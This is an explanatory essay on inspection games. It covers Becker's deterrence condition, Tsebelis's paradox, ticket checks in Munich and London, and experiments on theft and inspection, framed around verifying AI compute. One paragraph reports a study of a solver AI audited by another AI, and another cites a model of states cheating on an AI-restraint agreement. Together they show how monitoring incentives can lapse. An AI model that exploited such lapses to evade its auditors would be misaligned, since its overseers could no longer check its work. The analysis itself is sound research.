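# Can Monitoring Eliminate Violations? Inspection Games, Shared Resources and the Verification of AI Compute

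## What it would mean for monitoring to end violations

A compliance regime is a set of rules together with the monitoring and penalties meant to make people, firms or states follow them. Examples include income tax with its audits and arms treaties with their inspectors. Researchers have recently proposed such regimes for compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation those chips perform. Can monitoring bring rule-breaking to zero, or does some of it persist because the inspector and the inspected party keep responding to each other? The study of inspection games addresses this question. It is a branch of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from the arms control problems of the 1960s to auditing, insurance and environmental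 surveillance.

Many railways let passengers board without passing a gate and send staff through the carriages to check tickets. In this example, the railway is the inspector, the party that checks whether others follow a rule, and the passenger is the inspectee, the party that must follow it. The violation rate is the share of opportunities to break the rule that inspectees take, whether or not anyone notices. If 35 of 1,000 passengers ride without paying, the violation rate is 3.5 percent.

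Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, estimated fare evasion at the same figure, 3.5 percent, for the year to March 2026. TfL (2026) gives 2.6 percent for buses, 5.0 percent for the Underground and 7.3 percent for trams. Inside Croydon's *Fare evasion on trams is three times worse than on buses* (2026) points out that the trams have no gates and no staff watching passengers board.

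The railway and its passengers each choose a strategy. If the railway checked only the 8:15 on Mondays, passengers would soon learn to buy tickets for that train, and more of them would dodge fares on other trains, so the railway does better to check at random. A mixed strategy is one that chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. Examples are a railway that checks each trip with probability one in four and a passenger who dodges the fare on each trip with probability one in fifty.

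A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the railway never checks tickets and everyone rides free. The passengers have no reason to change, but the railway does, so this is not an equilibrium. Avenhaus (2004) observes in *Applications of Inspection Games* that a single inspector on a barely policed network would collect a lot of fines.

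### Three results that pass for success

"Ending violations" can mean that nobody violates, that violations are rare, or that inspectors catch the violations that occur. A railway, for example, can achieve one of these without achieving another.

If a railway checks one trip in four and charges a fine of five times the fare, every passenger who weighs the odds buys a ticket (the arithmetic comes below), so in equilibrium nobody dodges the fare. Yet a passenger who dodged anyway would get away with it three times out of four. Monitoring can therefore deter every violation even if it would miss most of those that occurred. In one worked example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of countries that agree to restrain AI development, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

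In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks in Munich, the railway can make violations as rare as it likes by raising the fine, but it can't eliminate them. The railway weighs the cost of each check against the fines it brings in, and there is an equilibrium in which the share of unpaid trips equals the cost of one check divided by the fine. If a check costs 1 and the fine is 50, passengers dodge the fare on 2 percent of trips. Raising the fine to 100 lowers that to 1 percent. No finite fine brings it to zero as long as checks cost something, because a railway whose passengers all paid would have no reason to pay for checks.

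Catching every violation is also different from ending violations. If an inspector stood at every carriage door and the only penalty for not having a ticket were having to buy one, every violator would be caught. But passengers would lose nothing by trying to board without a ticket, so they would have no reason to buy one in advance, and the violation rate could be anything.

People often judge a monitoring regime by how many violators it catches, because inspectors can count them. Switzerland's transport operators caught 1.17 million passengers without a valid ticket in 2024, up from just over a million the year before. Le News' *Continued rise in number of fare evaders caught on Swiss public transport* (2026) reports that the operators partly attribute the rise to more frequent inspections and better detection, and that nobody knows how many fare evaders go undetected. The number caught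 could therefore rise even as the violation rate falls. Similarly, a railway would record no violations in a year if every passenger were deterred, or if it had no inspectors.

Which result matters depends on how much harm one violation does. London's transport authority wants fare evasion at 1.5 percent or less by 2030/31, and a transport network can run well at that level. The same rate is much less acceptable if a single secret violation could decide the outcome, as with a hidden weapons programme. In that case, even a good chance of catching the violator may be worth little unless the catch comes in time.

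### The rational offender

The simplest theory of why people obey a rule they would rather break comes from the economist Gary Becker, who started on it in the 1960s while late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, recalls weighing the chance of a parking ticket and the size of the penalty against the price of a car park, and deciding to park illegally on the street. (There was no ticket.)

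Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned that sum into a general theory. A person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ in their benefits and costs. The offender takes two things as given: the detection probability, which is the chance that inspectors find a violation if someone commits it, and the penalty that follows. (Becker's own probability is that of conviction, which for a fare dodger comes to nearly the same thing.)

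Call the detection probability *p*. Let *g* be what the violator gains if nobody catches them, and *F* what they lose if somebody does, both measured against complying. A violation then yields *g* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *F* with probability *p*, while compliance yields zero. Complying is best when

*pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*).

This is the deterrence condition: a violation's expected penalty must be at least as large as its expected gain.

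Suppose the fare is 10 and the fine is 50. A dodger who escapes saves the fare, so *g* = 10. A dodger who is caught pays 50 where an honest passenger would have paid 10, so *F* = 40. The condition gives *p* ≥ 10/50 = 0.2. If inspectors check one trip in five, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8 and the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the passenger has no preference. If they check one in four, paying is strictly better. If they check one in ten, dodging saves 5 a trip on average, and a passenger who cares only about money will never buy a ticket.

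In Becker's version of the sum, the offender keeps the gain even after a conviction and pays the whole punishment on top, so dodging yields 10 − 50*p* on average, which reaches zero at the same 0.2. Avenhaus, working from Munich's fares, defines the threshold as the fare divided by the fine. These are all the same condition, but it is easy to mix them up and count the fare twice.

Raising either *p* or *F* can satisfy this condition. With *g* at 10, raising *F* from 40 to 90 halves the necessary detection probability from 20 to 10 percent, and an *F* of 990 brings it down to 1 percent. For any gain, some combination of *p* and *F* makes violation unprofitable on average, so in this account a large enough *p* or *F* would end violations. Becker writes that if deterrence were the only aim, society could push *p* close to 1 and set punishments above the gain, and the number of offences "could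 be reduced almost at will."

Passengers differ, though, and eliminating fare dodging requires meeting the condition for the most tempted of them. Someone on a longer trip with a fare of 30, facing the same fine of 50, needs a detection probability of 0.6 before paying makes sense. Passengers also differ in their attitudes to risk. Checking one trip in five with a fine of 50 costs a habitual dodger the same on average as checking one in fifty with a fine of 500, but the rare large fine deters a cautious passenger more, while the frequent small one deters a passenger who likes risk more. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment. In his theory, this implies that offenders, on balance, like risk.

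Becker asks "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished." He adds up the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, and looks for the lowest total. Police, courts and prisons cost money, though a fine costs society almost nothing because the state gains what the offender loses. The lowest total will usually leave some offences. These remain because society has decided that preventing them costs more than it is worth, so Becker's result does not show that monitoring cannot prevent them.

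If offenders respond only to the average penalty, society could cut *p* almost to nothing, raise the fine *F* to match, and save most of the cost of inspection. But Becker himself recognized that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, so raising *F* can lower *p*. *Incentive-compatible public transportation fares with random inspection* (2022) reviews later work in which economists found other settings where the largest possible fine is not the best one.

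### What passengers do with the odds

Some passengers do make Becker's calculation. KPBS (2015) reported on a group in Stockholm that insures fare dodgers. Members pay about $12 a month into a fund that covers their fines of about $120 each. The fund had money left over, so the average member was fined less than once every ten months. A weekly pass cost about $35, or roughly $150 a month. The deterrence condition clearly fails here, because the premium, which is a market price for the risk of being fined, was less than a tenth of the fare.

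The sums are closer in Switzerland. Fines there rise from 100 francs for a first offence to 140 for a second and 170 for a third, plus 10 francs each time for the unpaid fare. Le News calculates that a passenger who would otherwise spend 100 francs a month on fares saves money over four months by not paying, if inspectors catch them fewer than three times. Being caught twice costs 260 francs, less than the 400 saved, but a third time raises the total to 440. A third offence within two years can also lead to a criminal complaint, which is harder to value in francs.

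In London the condition appears to fail by a wide margin, but most people still pay. CILT's *£200 million lost per year due to rise in fare dodging* (2026) cites 400,000 unpaid journeys on a typical weekday, or around 100 million a year excluding weekends. The transport authority issued 69,001 penalty fares and reported 21,533 further cases for possible prosecution, fewer than one for every thousand unpaid journeys. (Inspectors also put charges on contactless cards, which would raise the ratio somewhat.) With £200 million lost, the average unpaid fare is about £2, so with a £100 penalty, dodging saves money on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 2 percent. A passenger who thought only about money would dodge wherever the gates allowed it, yet only 3.5 percent evade. Gates and the fear of a criminal record explain some of the difference. Another reason, given in Becker's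 Nobel lecture, is that many people refrain from profitable offences on moral grounds, even when they are in no danger of being caught.

So a low violation rate does not show that the deterrence condition holds. Conversely, more checking may fail to deter some violators. *Effects of Increasing the Certainty of Punishment* (Killias, Scheidegger and Nordenson, 2009) reports a large and lasting fall in fare-dodging when Zurich's suburban railway brought back ticket checks on virtually all trains after 9 p.m. The fall extended to other hours of the day, but past a certain point, more certainty of detection brought no further drop.

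Barabino, Carra and Currie (2024), in *Fare inspection in proof-of-payment transit networks*, review the wider evidence and find it mixed. In Melbourne, doubling the rate of ticket checks would cut tram evasion by about a third. If each further doubling cut the remaining evasion by the same proportion, which is a guess and perhaps an optimistic one, eight times as many checks would still leave about 30 percent of the original evasion. Studies elsewhere found no clear relation between checks and evasion, perhaps partly because operators define evaders differently.

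Some of the remaining violations have nothing to do with incentives. Avenhaus mentions passengers who own a monthly pass and leave it at home, and fines can't stop people from forgetting altogether. Some occur because the *p* in the deterrence condition is the violator's own detection probability, which practised dodgers work to keep below the average. Regular dodgers in Munich often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. In Brussels, where the operator checked 1.9 million tickets in 2025, passengers post the live location of inspections online, according to The Brussels Times' *Fare dodgers beware*.

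### The other half of the parking problem

Walking from his car to the examination, Becker reflected that the city had probably made a similar calculation, setting its patrols and fines by its guess at what drivers would do. He first asked the student to work out the best behaviour for both drivers and the city, which he had not yet done himself.

In the 1968 model, society chooses *p* once, and it stays fixed. Real inspectors, unless something binds them to a policy in advance, have to keep deciding whether to search, even when every passenger on the train has paid. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that the ticket inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost, and fuller compliance would have reduced that share.

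Harsher penalties do not solve this problem. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to a pair of AI models, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. It finds that stronger penalties for the solver can also weaken the auditor's incentive to look, since most audits then turn up nothing. Even a willing inspector may be unable to audit. In the model in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025), a firm that goes long enough without an audit concludes that the inspector probably cannot carry one out, and starts to commit violations, although the inspector may be trying as hard as it can. If an audit finds nothing, the firm may still have cheated, because audits miss some violations.

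A passenger can use Becker's condition to decide what to do for a given *p*. What changes when the inspector also makes choices, makes mistakes, gets tired or runs short of money?

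## Why violations persist when the inspector decides afresh each time

Becker's passenger faces a fixed chance of a ticket check. In the one-shot inspection game, the railway also chooses whether to inspect. Each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and the railway isn't bound by any policy it announced beforehand. A railway and its passengers play something close to this game repeatedly if, every morning, the railway decides whether to send out inspectors and the passengers decide whether to buy tickets.

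### Four outcomes and no resting place

The passenger still gains *g* by dodging unchecked and loses *F* if caught. The railway now loses *c* when it makes a check and *h* when it fails to check a dodger. In this model, a check always exposes a dodger and the railway then recovers the fare, so it loses only *c*. Each box gives the passenger's payoff first and the railway's second.

| | Railway checks | Railway doesn't check |
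|---|---|---|
| Passenger pays | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |
| Passenger dodges | −*F*, −*c* | *g*, −*h* |

If the railway always checks, the passenger should pay. But if the passenger always pays, the railway should stop checking and save *c*. If the railway never checks, the passenger should dodge the fare and gain *g*. And if the passenger always dodges, the railway should check, because losing *c* is better than losing *h*. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the same cycle. For every pair of fixed actions, one side wants to switch, and its switch gives the other side a reason to switch too, so no such pair is an equilibrium.

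The chase depends on *c* lying between 0 and *h*. If a check cost more than the loss it prevents, the railway would never check and everyone would dodge. (Free checks end the chase at the other extreme, with full compliance.)

### Making the other side indifferent

In the only remaining equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. Let *p* be the share of trips the railway checks and *v* the violation rate.

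The passenger is willing to do either only if the railway checks at exactly the threshold in Becker's deterrence condition:

*p* = *g* / (*g* + *F*).

The railway loses *c* on every trip it checks. On a trip it doesn't check, it loses *h* with probability *v*. It is willing to do either only if

*c* = *vh*, which gives *v* = *c* / *h*.

If *g* = 10, *F* = 40, *c* = 1 and *h* = 20, the railway checks 20 percent of trips and passengers dodge the fare on 5 percent. (An *h* of 20 could be a lost fare of 10 plus 10 for the ill will of passengers who paid.) Out of 1,000 trips, 50 are unpaid and the checks catch 10 of those.

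If passengers dodged on only 4 percent of trips, skipping a check would cost the railway 0.8 on average, less than the 1 it pays to make one. The railway would stop checking, and soon everyone would dodge. At 6 percent, skipping a check would cost 1.2, so the railway would check every trip and the dodging would stop. At 5 percent, a check is just worth its cost. Dodging can't stay at zero because the railway wouldn't keep paying for inspectors who never found anything.

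In Becker's theory, a railway that checks slightly more than 20 percent of trips gets full compliance. But if the railway decides afresh each time, it has no reason to keep checking that often once everyone complies, so its checking rate falls back to the 20 percent threshold.

Passengers don't have to randomize this carefully. Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, points out that a mixed strategy only needs to look random to the other side. An American football captain could choose plays by whether the seconds left on the clock are odd or even, and his choices would look random as long as the defence hadn't worked this out. Similarly, one passenger in twenty might dodge on every trip while the other nineteen always pay. If the inspectors can't tell them apart, the railway faces the same 5 percent chance of dodging as it would if every passenger dodged at random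 on one trip in twenty.

Suppose instead that one passenger in ten has a fare of 30, so paying is worthwhile for them only if the railway checks at least 60 percent of trips. If the inspectors can't pick these passengers out, and an unpaid trip costs the railway 20 whoever takes it, the railway ends up checking 60 percent of trips. Everyone with the cheaper fare pays, and half of those with the higher fare dodge, which is again 5 percent of all passengers. The passengers' payoffs determine which of them dodge, but the total number depends on the railway's payoffs.

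### Doubling the penalty

If passengers are identical again and *F* doubles to 80, everyone pays at first, because the railway is still checking 20 percent of trips and a dodger would gain 8 and lose 16 on average. But then the inspectors find nobody, each check wastes 1, and the railway cuts back. Once it checks fewer than 10/90 of trips, about 11 percent, dodging is profitable again, and passengers return to it until the violation rate is high enough to justify the checks. That rate is still *c*/*h*, or 5 percent, because doubling the penalty changes neither *c* nor *h*.

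Under the harsher penalty, 50 out of 1,000 trips are still unpaid, but the checks now catch between five and six of them instead of ten.

The railway hasn't gained either. Before the change, it spent 0.2 per trip on checks and lost 0.8 to dodgers it missed. Now it spends 0.11 and loses 0.89, so the 0.09 it saves on checks is offset by the extra 0.09 it loses to uncaught dodgers.

Rasmusen gives a football version of the paradox in which the attacking team passes on 4 plays in 15. If the captain becomes jealous of the attention his receivers get and comes to dislike passing, he still passes just as often, but the defence changes. Knowing that he is reluctant to pass, it prepares for a run 67 percent of the time instead of 60, which makes passing just attractive enough to offset his jealousy.

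### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to criticize Becker's whole approach to crime. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), he argues that someone without an umbrella can weigh the chance of rain against the nuisance of staying in, because the weather doesn't depend on who goes out. But a driver in a hurry can't treat the chance of being caught as fixed, because the police respond to how much speeding there is. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he had only nature to deal with until he found a footprint and began fortifying his house.

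No single driver affects what the police do, though. For one driver, the chance of meeting a patrol is fixed, and Becker's calculation is right. Tsebelis answers that drivers don't need to think strategically about the police. If drivers and police each do whatever has been working better lately, the mixed equilibrium is still the only pair of speeding and patrol rates at which both sides stop adjusting. Becker's calculation goes wrong when used to predict the total amount of speeding. A higher fine makes each driver less willing to speed at the current level of patrols, but speeding may not fall once the police have changed the patrols.

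The same reasoning applies to rewards for good behaviour. Suppose passengers who pay get a benefit worth 5. This lowers *g* from 10 to 5 and raises *F* from 40 to 45, because a dodger now forgoes the benefit. The railway checks 10 percent of trips instead of 20, and the violation rate stays at 5 percent. Tsebelis draws the same conclusion about welfare policies meant to make crime less attractive. He also concludes that when managers use bonuses or threats to keep their staff in line, the staff misbehave as often as before and the managers monitor them less.

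As evidence that penalties don't matter, Tsebelis mainly cites a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime at all. That finding fits the inspection game, but it would fit a moderate deterrent effect and poor data just as well. Tsebelis also mentions that legal systems tend to get stricter when crime rises, so harsh penalties and high crime may appear together even if the penalties reduce crime.

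Tsebelis advises anyone who wants fewer violations to change the inspector's payoffs. Halving the cost of a check to 0.5 halves the violation rate to 2.5 percent. Doubling the railway's loss from a missed fare dodger to 40 has the same effect. A city could do this by cutting the railway's subsidy for each unpaid trip that a survey finds. Oddly, neither change makes the railway check more often. It still checks 20 percent of trips, but checking is now worthwhile at a lower rate of dodging.

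Not every change to an inspector's incentives works like this. Adamson and Rentschler (2025), in *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*, answer Tsebelis's criticism with a model in which officers and thieves both randomize where they go, so their choices determine the chance of arrest. In their experiment, reprimanding officers more severely for punishing innocent people did not change the amount of crime.

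### What the critics reject

Most of the replies to Tsebelis dispute the game itself. In *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco rejects the assumption that the two sides play only once. Police who will be on the same road tomorrow may have reason to patrol today, even if today's patrol isn't worthwhile on its own, because it keeps up their reputation. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) studies such an inspector facing a population of short-sighted would-be criminals. But repetition doesn't guarantee compliance. Rasmusen notes that the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has a huge variety of equilibria, some with full cooperation and some with none, and a repeated inspection game is likely to have good and bad equilibria as well.

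In the same exchange, Peter Ordeshook objects to having only two players and alleges technical errors. At least one of Tsebelis's general theorems, that a two-player game with no equilibrium in fixed actions has exactly one mixed equilibrium, is indeed false. One counterexample combines two copies of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, and gives both players their worst payoff if they choose different copies. No pair of fixed actions is stable, but each copy has its own mixed equilibrium. This error doesn't affect the result for the two-by-two inspection game, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

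A more serious objection is that the game leaves out the inspector's supervisor. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, argues that Tsebelis's police can undo the legislature's work only if nobody supervises them, and that in reality somebody does. A mayor who wants less speeding can order the patrols to continue after drivers have slowed down. This is a good but incomplete reply, because the mayor must then decide at every budget whether to keep paying for patrols that catch hardly anyone. Munich's treasurer was a supervisor too, and his office pressed for fewer checks, complaining that the ticket inspectors didn't pay for themselves. Supervision helps if the supervisor cares more about violations than the inspector does, or finds it harder to cut inspections once violations fall.

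Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, reject three assumptions, the most important being that both sides move at once. They show that incentives affect behaviour again if the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had argued that the order of moves makes no difference, because if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop speeding and the police would then want to cut the patrols. But police who have moved first can't take their move back, even if they want to. An announced policy that the inspector cannot quietly abandon can therefore bring violations to zero.

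Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also find that, even with simultaneous moves, the paradox holds only for small enough changes in payoffs. For example, a reward of 5 for paying passengers changed only the number of checks. A reward above 10 exceeds the fare, so passengers would pay even if the railway never checked, and the violation rate drops to zero. A bigger fine can't do this in the two-by-two game, because a dodger whom nobody checks still gains 10, however large *F* is.

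The remaining condition is that the choices are discrete, so the railway either checks a trip at a fixed cost or doesn't check it. In practice a railway can vary how much it checks, and the last check of the day usually costs more than the first, because the first uses staff already on the train and the last requires overtime pay. Say one more check costs 1 when the railway checks 20 percent of trips, and proportionally less as it checks fewer. Doubling *F* to 80 still lowers the check rate to 11 percent. But at that rate one more check costs only 0.56, so the railway is willing to make it when just 2.8 percent of passengers dodge the fare. The higher penalty therefore cuts violations by nearly half.

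This refinement removes most of the paradox. Tsebelis is right that a penalty affects violations only through the inspector, but the claim that it therefore has no effect holds only if every check costs the same and the inspector gains nothing from a larger penalty.

### Ticket checks in Munich

On Munich's public transport the inspector does gain from a larger penalty, because in Avenhaus's model the railway keeps the fine. With a fare of 10, a fine of 50 and a cost of 1 per check, the railway nets 9 from a paying passenger it checks and 10 from one it doesn't. It nets 49 from a dodger it catches and nothing from one who escapes. (On these numbers an inspector would much rather meet a dodger than an honest passenger.)

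Whatever the two sides choose, either the passenger or the inspector would still gain by switching. Solving the game the same way gives the 2 percent of unpaid trips mentioned earlier (the cost of a check divided by the fine) and a check rate of 20 percent (the fare divided by the fine). Doubling the fine halves both rates. Kolokoltsov and colleagues get a similar result in a version where inspectors receive the fine but sometimes miss the offender.

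Part of the paradox remains. If the fare doubles to 20 and the fine stays at 50, passengers still dodge on 2 percent of trips. The railway checks 40 percent of trips instead of 20, which offsets the extra temptation. The fine reduces dodging in this model because the railway keeps the money, which gives it a reason to check. A speeding fine that goes to the national treasury gives the local police no such reason, and neither does a prison sentence, which brings in no money.

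In Avenhaus's equilibrium the inspectors break even, because each check costs 1 and has a 2 percent chance of bringing in a fine of 50. The passenger pays an average of 10 per trip, whether they buy tickets or dodge the fare and are sometimes fined. The railway keeps 9.8 of that after paying for inspections.

Avenhaus compares this model with the real system in Munich, where the rate of checks was roughly the fare divided by the fine, matching the model. But the inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost, so they must have been catching about half as many dodgers as the model predicts. Avenhaus suspects that the checks weren't random enough. He mentions regular dodgers who knew the inspectors by sight, and thinks the inspectors also made too little allowance for passengers who travel unusually often, at unusual hours or for unusually long. Work on arms control suggests dividing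 the cases into groups and inspecting most heavily where violators gain most, though violations will also concentrate there.

The treasurer's figures could also mean that the inspections were working. If the railway checked slightly more than its fine income justified, fewer passengers would dodge fares, and the inspections would lose money because there were fewer fines to collect. Dodgers evading the inspectors would produce the same loss, so the accounts alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

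### Where zero comes back

In the one-shot game the violation rate is *c*/*h*, so it reaches zero if *c* does. Avenhaus's model of arms control leaves out inspection costs, perhaps reasonably, since a hidden weapons programme matters far more than an inspector's salary. A state gains if it violates a treaty undetected and loses if inspectors find out. Avenhaus shows that compliance is the state's only equilibrium strategy as long as an inspection is likely enough to detect a violation, and the threshold is again *g*/(*g* + *F*). If there were any chance of a violation, an inspector with no costs would always inspect, and the state would then do better to comply. (False alarms spoil this result even when inspection is free.)

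If inspections cost nothing, an inspector facing a state that always complies is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Full compliance is therefore only weakly supported, but a small inspection cost still keeps violations rare. With *h* at 20, the violation rate is 0.5 percent if each check costs 0.1, and 0.05 percent if each check costs 0.01.

Inspection can also pay for itself, but not through fines alone, because revenue from fines falls as compliance improves. The inspector has to break even on a check that finds nothing. That could happen if a ministry pays the railway for each check regardless of the result, or if conductors already walk through the train to help passengers and check tickets on the way.

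Heavy penalties can stop dodging when only some of the checks are free. Suppose the conductors can check 10 percent of trips for free, and each further check costs 1. If *F* is 40, the railway must check 20 percent of trips to deter dodging, so it has to pay for half of its checks. Those checks are worth paying for only if at least 5 percent of passengers dodge, so dodging stays at 5 percent. If *F* is above 90, the free checks are enough to deter everyone.

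## What happens when both sides adjust by experience

Even if the mixed equilibrium is the only point at which both sides stop adjusting, as Tsebelis argued, they may never get there.

### Going round the equilibrium

At equilibrium in the ticket example, passengers dodge the fare on 5 percent of trips and the railway checks 20 percent. Suppose neither side knows these numbers. Passengers gradually dodge more often when dodging has been cheaper than paying, which happens whenever the railway checks fewer than 20 percent of trips. The railway adds checks when they have been worth their cost, which happens whenever passengers dodge on more than 5 percent of trips.

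Suppose dodging and checks both start at 10 percent, and each side adjusts at a speed proportional to the money at stake. Both pay at first, so both increase. By the time the railway checks 20 percent of trips, dodging has reached 23 percent. Dodging then starts to fall, but it is still far above 5 percent, so the railway keeps adding checks until they peak at about 35 percent. As the railway cuts back, it still checks more than enough to deter dodging, which keeps falling to about 0.15 percent. With almost nobody left to catch, the railway cuts its checks to 9 percent, dodging recovers, and the cycle starts again.

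Both sides overshoot because each responds to what the other is doing now, so the railway does not slow its adjustment when its own checking rate passes 20 percent.

Luciano Andreozzi analysed these cycles in 2002 with the replicator equations, a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy spreads faster the more it outperforms the average. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive a version for groups of different sizes in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. The cycles stay the same size, which depends on where the two rates started. Over a full cycle, the violation rate averages exactly *c*/*h*, or 5 percent here. The checking rate ends the cycle where it began, so the railway's reasons for adding and cutting checks must cancel out, which requires dodging to average 5 percent. A heavier penalty does not change this average, so the paradox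 still holds even though neither side is at the equilibrium.

A single year's figures could therefore be misleading. *Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance in a Spatial Evolutionary Game Model* (Salomão and Rocha, 2018) gives an example in which the equilibrium has 30 percent of firms polluting illegally and 78 percent of auditors inspecting. The simulation starts with 65 percent of firms polluting and 35 percent of auditors inspecting. Inspection rises sharply, and the share of firms polluting falls to about 5 percent. The regime looks successful at that point, but inspection then drops to 10 percent and pollution returns.

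The cycles depend partly on who learns from whom. Salomão and Rocha place firms and auditors on a grid where they copy only their neighbours. For some inspection costs, the rates of pollution and inspection can then settle down, and the country escapes a state in which nearly every firm pollutes and hardly any auditor inspects. If inspection costs too much, compliance disappears instead.

### Can violations die out by chance?

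In the ticket example, the share of passengers who dodge falls as low as 0.15 percent. Among 1,000 passengers that is one or two people, and if they happen to buy tickets, nobody dodges. The replicator equations exclude this possibility because they describe an infinitely large population.

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens, who either commit a crime or don't, and 100 inspectors, who either inspect or don't. At each step the computer picks a random citizen and inspector to play each other, then a second pair. If the second citizen does better than the first, the first copies the second with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Inspectors copy each other in the same way, and no one changes strategy for any other reason.

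Every simulation therefore ends with all the citizens acting alike and all the inspectors acting alike. Once the last criminal reforms, citizens have no criminal left to copy, so crime stays at zero even if every inspector stops inspecting.

In this model the penalty matters again. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very large. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain from the crime. With penalties between these extremes, crime could take over the whole population in nearly every run.

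A large penalty works because people copy each other faster when more money is at stake. Criminals who are caught reform quickly, while inspectors are slow to notice that there is less to find, so crime can die out before they cut back on inspections. With a very small penalty, deterrence requires nearly all the inspectors to inspect, so the cycle passes close to the point where all of them do. Eventually, by chance, they all inspect at once. No lazy inspector is then left for the others to copy, so they all keep inspecting and crime slowly disappears.

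This zero is hard to believe outside the model. In the infinite version, a population with no crime and no inspection is unstable, because anyone who tried a crime would profit from it and others would follow. The finite version stays at zero only because nobody in it can think of a crime without seeing one. On a real railway, one passenger who skipped the fare out of curiosity, or a tourist who failed to buy a ticket by mistake, could restart the dodging.

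The starting point also lowers crime at first, because the simulations of penalties begin with half the inspectors inspecting, far more than a large penalty requires. In the infinite version, the same large penalty produces wider swings, and crime later peaks at close to 100 percent.

When inspectors are very few compared with citizens, Ishikawa and Fontanari find that the penalty again makes no difference. Inspectors then adjust so fast that the result depends on whether crime starts above or below the rate at which an inspection pays for itself, which is 5 percent on the railway. If fare dodging starts at 3 percent, all the inspectors soon give up and everyone ends up riding free. If it starts at 10 percent, all of them inspect and dodging disappears. Starting with less crime leads to more of it only because inspectors who have given up can't return to work without a colleague to copy,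 whereas a railway could order them to resume checks.

The more believable part of the argument is that inspectors may be slow to cut back, and a heavier penalty can reduce violations in the meantime.

### Students as thieves and inspectors

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes an experiment in which the sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested this with 196 students in Leipzig. The students first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors. They played 30 rounds, and their partners changed every round. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to see what one inspectee had done, and earned 10 for catching a thief. The penalty was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15, and half of the sessions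 began with the higher penalty.

The equilibrium theft rate is 5/10, or 50 percent, under both penalties. The equilibrium inspection rate is 5/6, or 83 percent, under the small penalty and 5/25, or 20 percent, under the large one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

| Penalty | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
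| 6 points, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25 points, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 points, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6 points, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

In Rauhut (2006), *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, theft stayed far above zero in every treatment. The larger penalty reduced theft by about 21 percentage points, although the theory predicts no change. It also reduced inspection, but only by about 15 points instead of the predicted 63.

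Both sides earned less than they could have. Under the large penalty, inspectors inspected 35 percent of the time, so a theft gained 5 points but lost 8.75 in penalties on average, yet students still stole at least a third of the time. Under the small penalty, theft was so common that an inspection usually earned more than it cost, but inspectors made one only about half the time. Inspectors may not have cared much, because a point was worth 2 cents to them, compared with 10 cents to an inspectee, and another inspection would have earned them only 2 to 4 cents on average.

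The students may also have needed more time to adjust. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) compares their choices with fictitious play, a learning model in which players expect their opponents to keep doing what they have done on average so far, and finds that they learned only slowly. Some of the fall in theft might therefore have reversed if the inspectors had had more than 15 rounds.

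Rauhut and Junker suspect a more lasting cause. They simulated 1,000 inspectees and 1,000 inspectors who remembered everything that had happened to them and responded to the average. Theft and inspection swung around the equilibrium, as in the replicator model, and the penalty had no effect on average theft. When they added random noise to the decisions, the swings faded and the penalty began to deter theft. Inspectors whose decisions are noisy don't cut back as far as they should when the penalty rises, so some of the extra risk to thieves remains.

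The simulated players matched the students best when their decisions were about half calculation and half chance. The researchers acknowledge that this figure depends on the kind of randomness they chose, and they judged the match from the typical ranges of theft and inspection. But the simulations do show that deterrence doesn't require perfect calculation, and in this game a larger penalty deters only players who calculate imperfectly.

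### Paying inspectors, and making them pay

Tsebelis advised changing the inspector's payoffs instead of the penalty. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this advice on 200 subjects in a similar game of theft and inspection. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as predicted, but they also increased inspection, which the theory doesn't predict. In both experiments, people responded to their opponents' incentives, but they also responded to their own more than the theory predicts.

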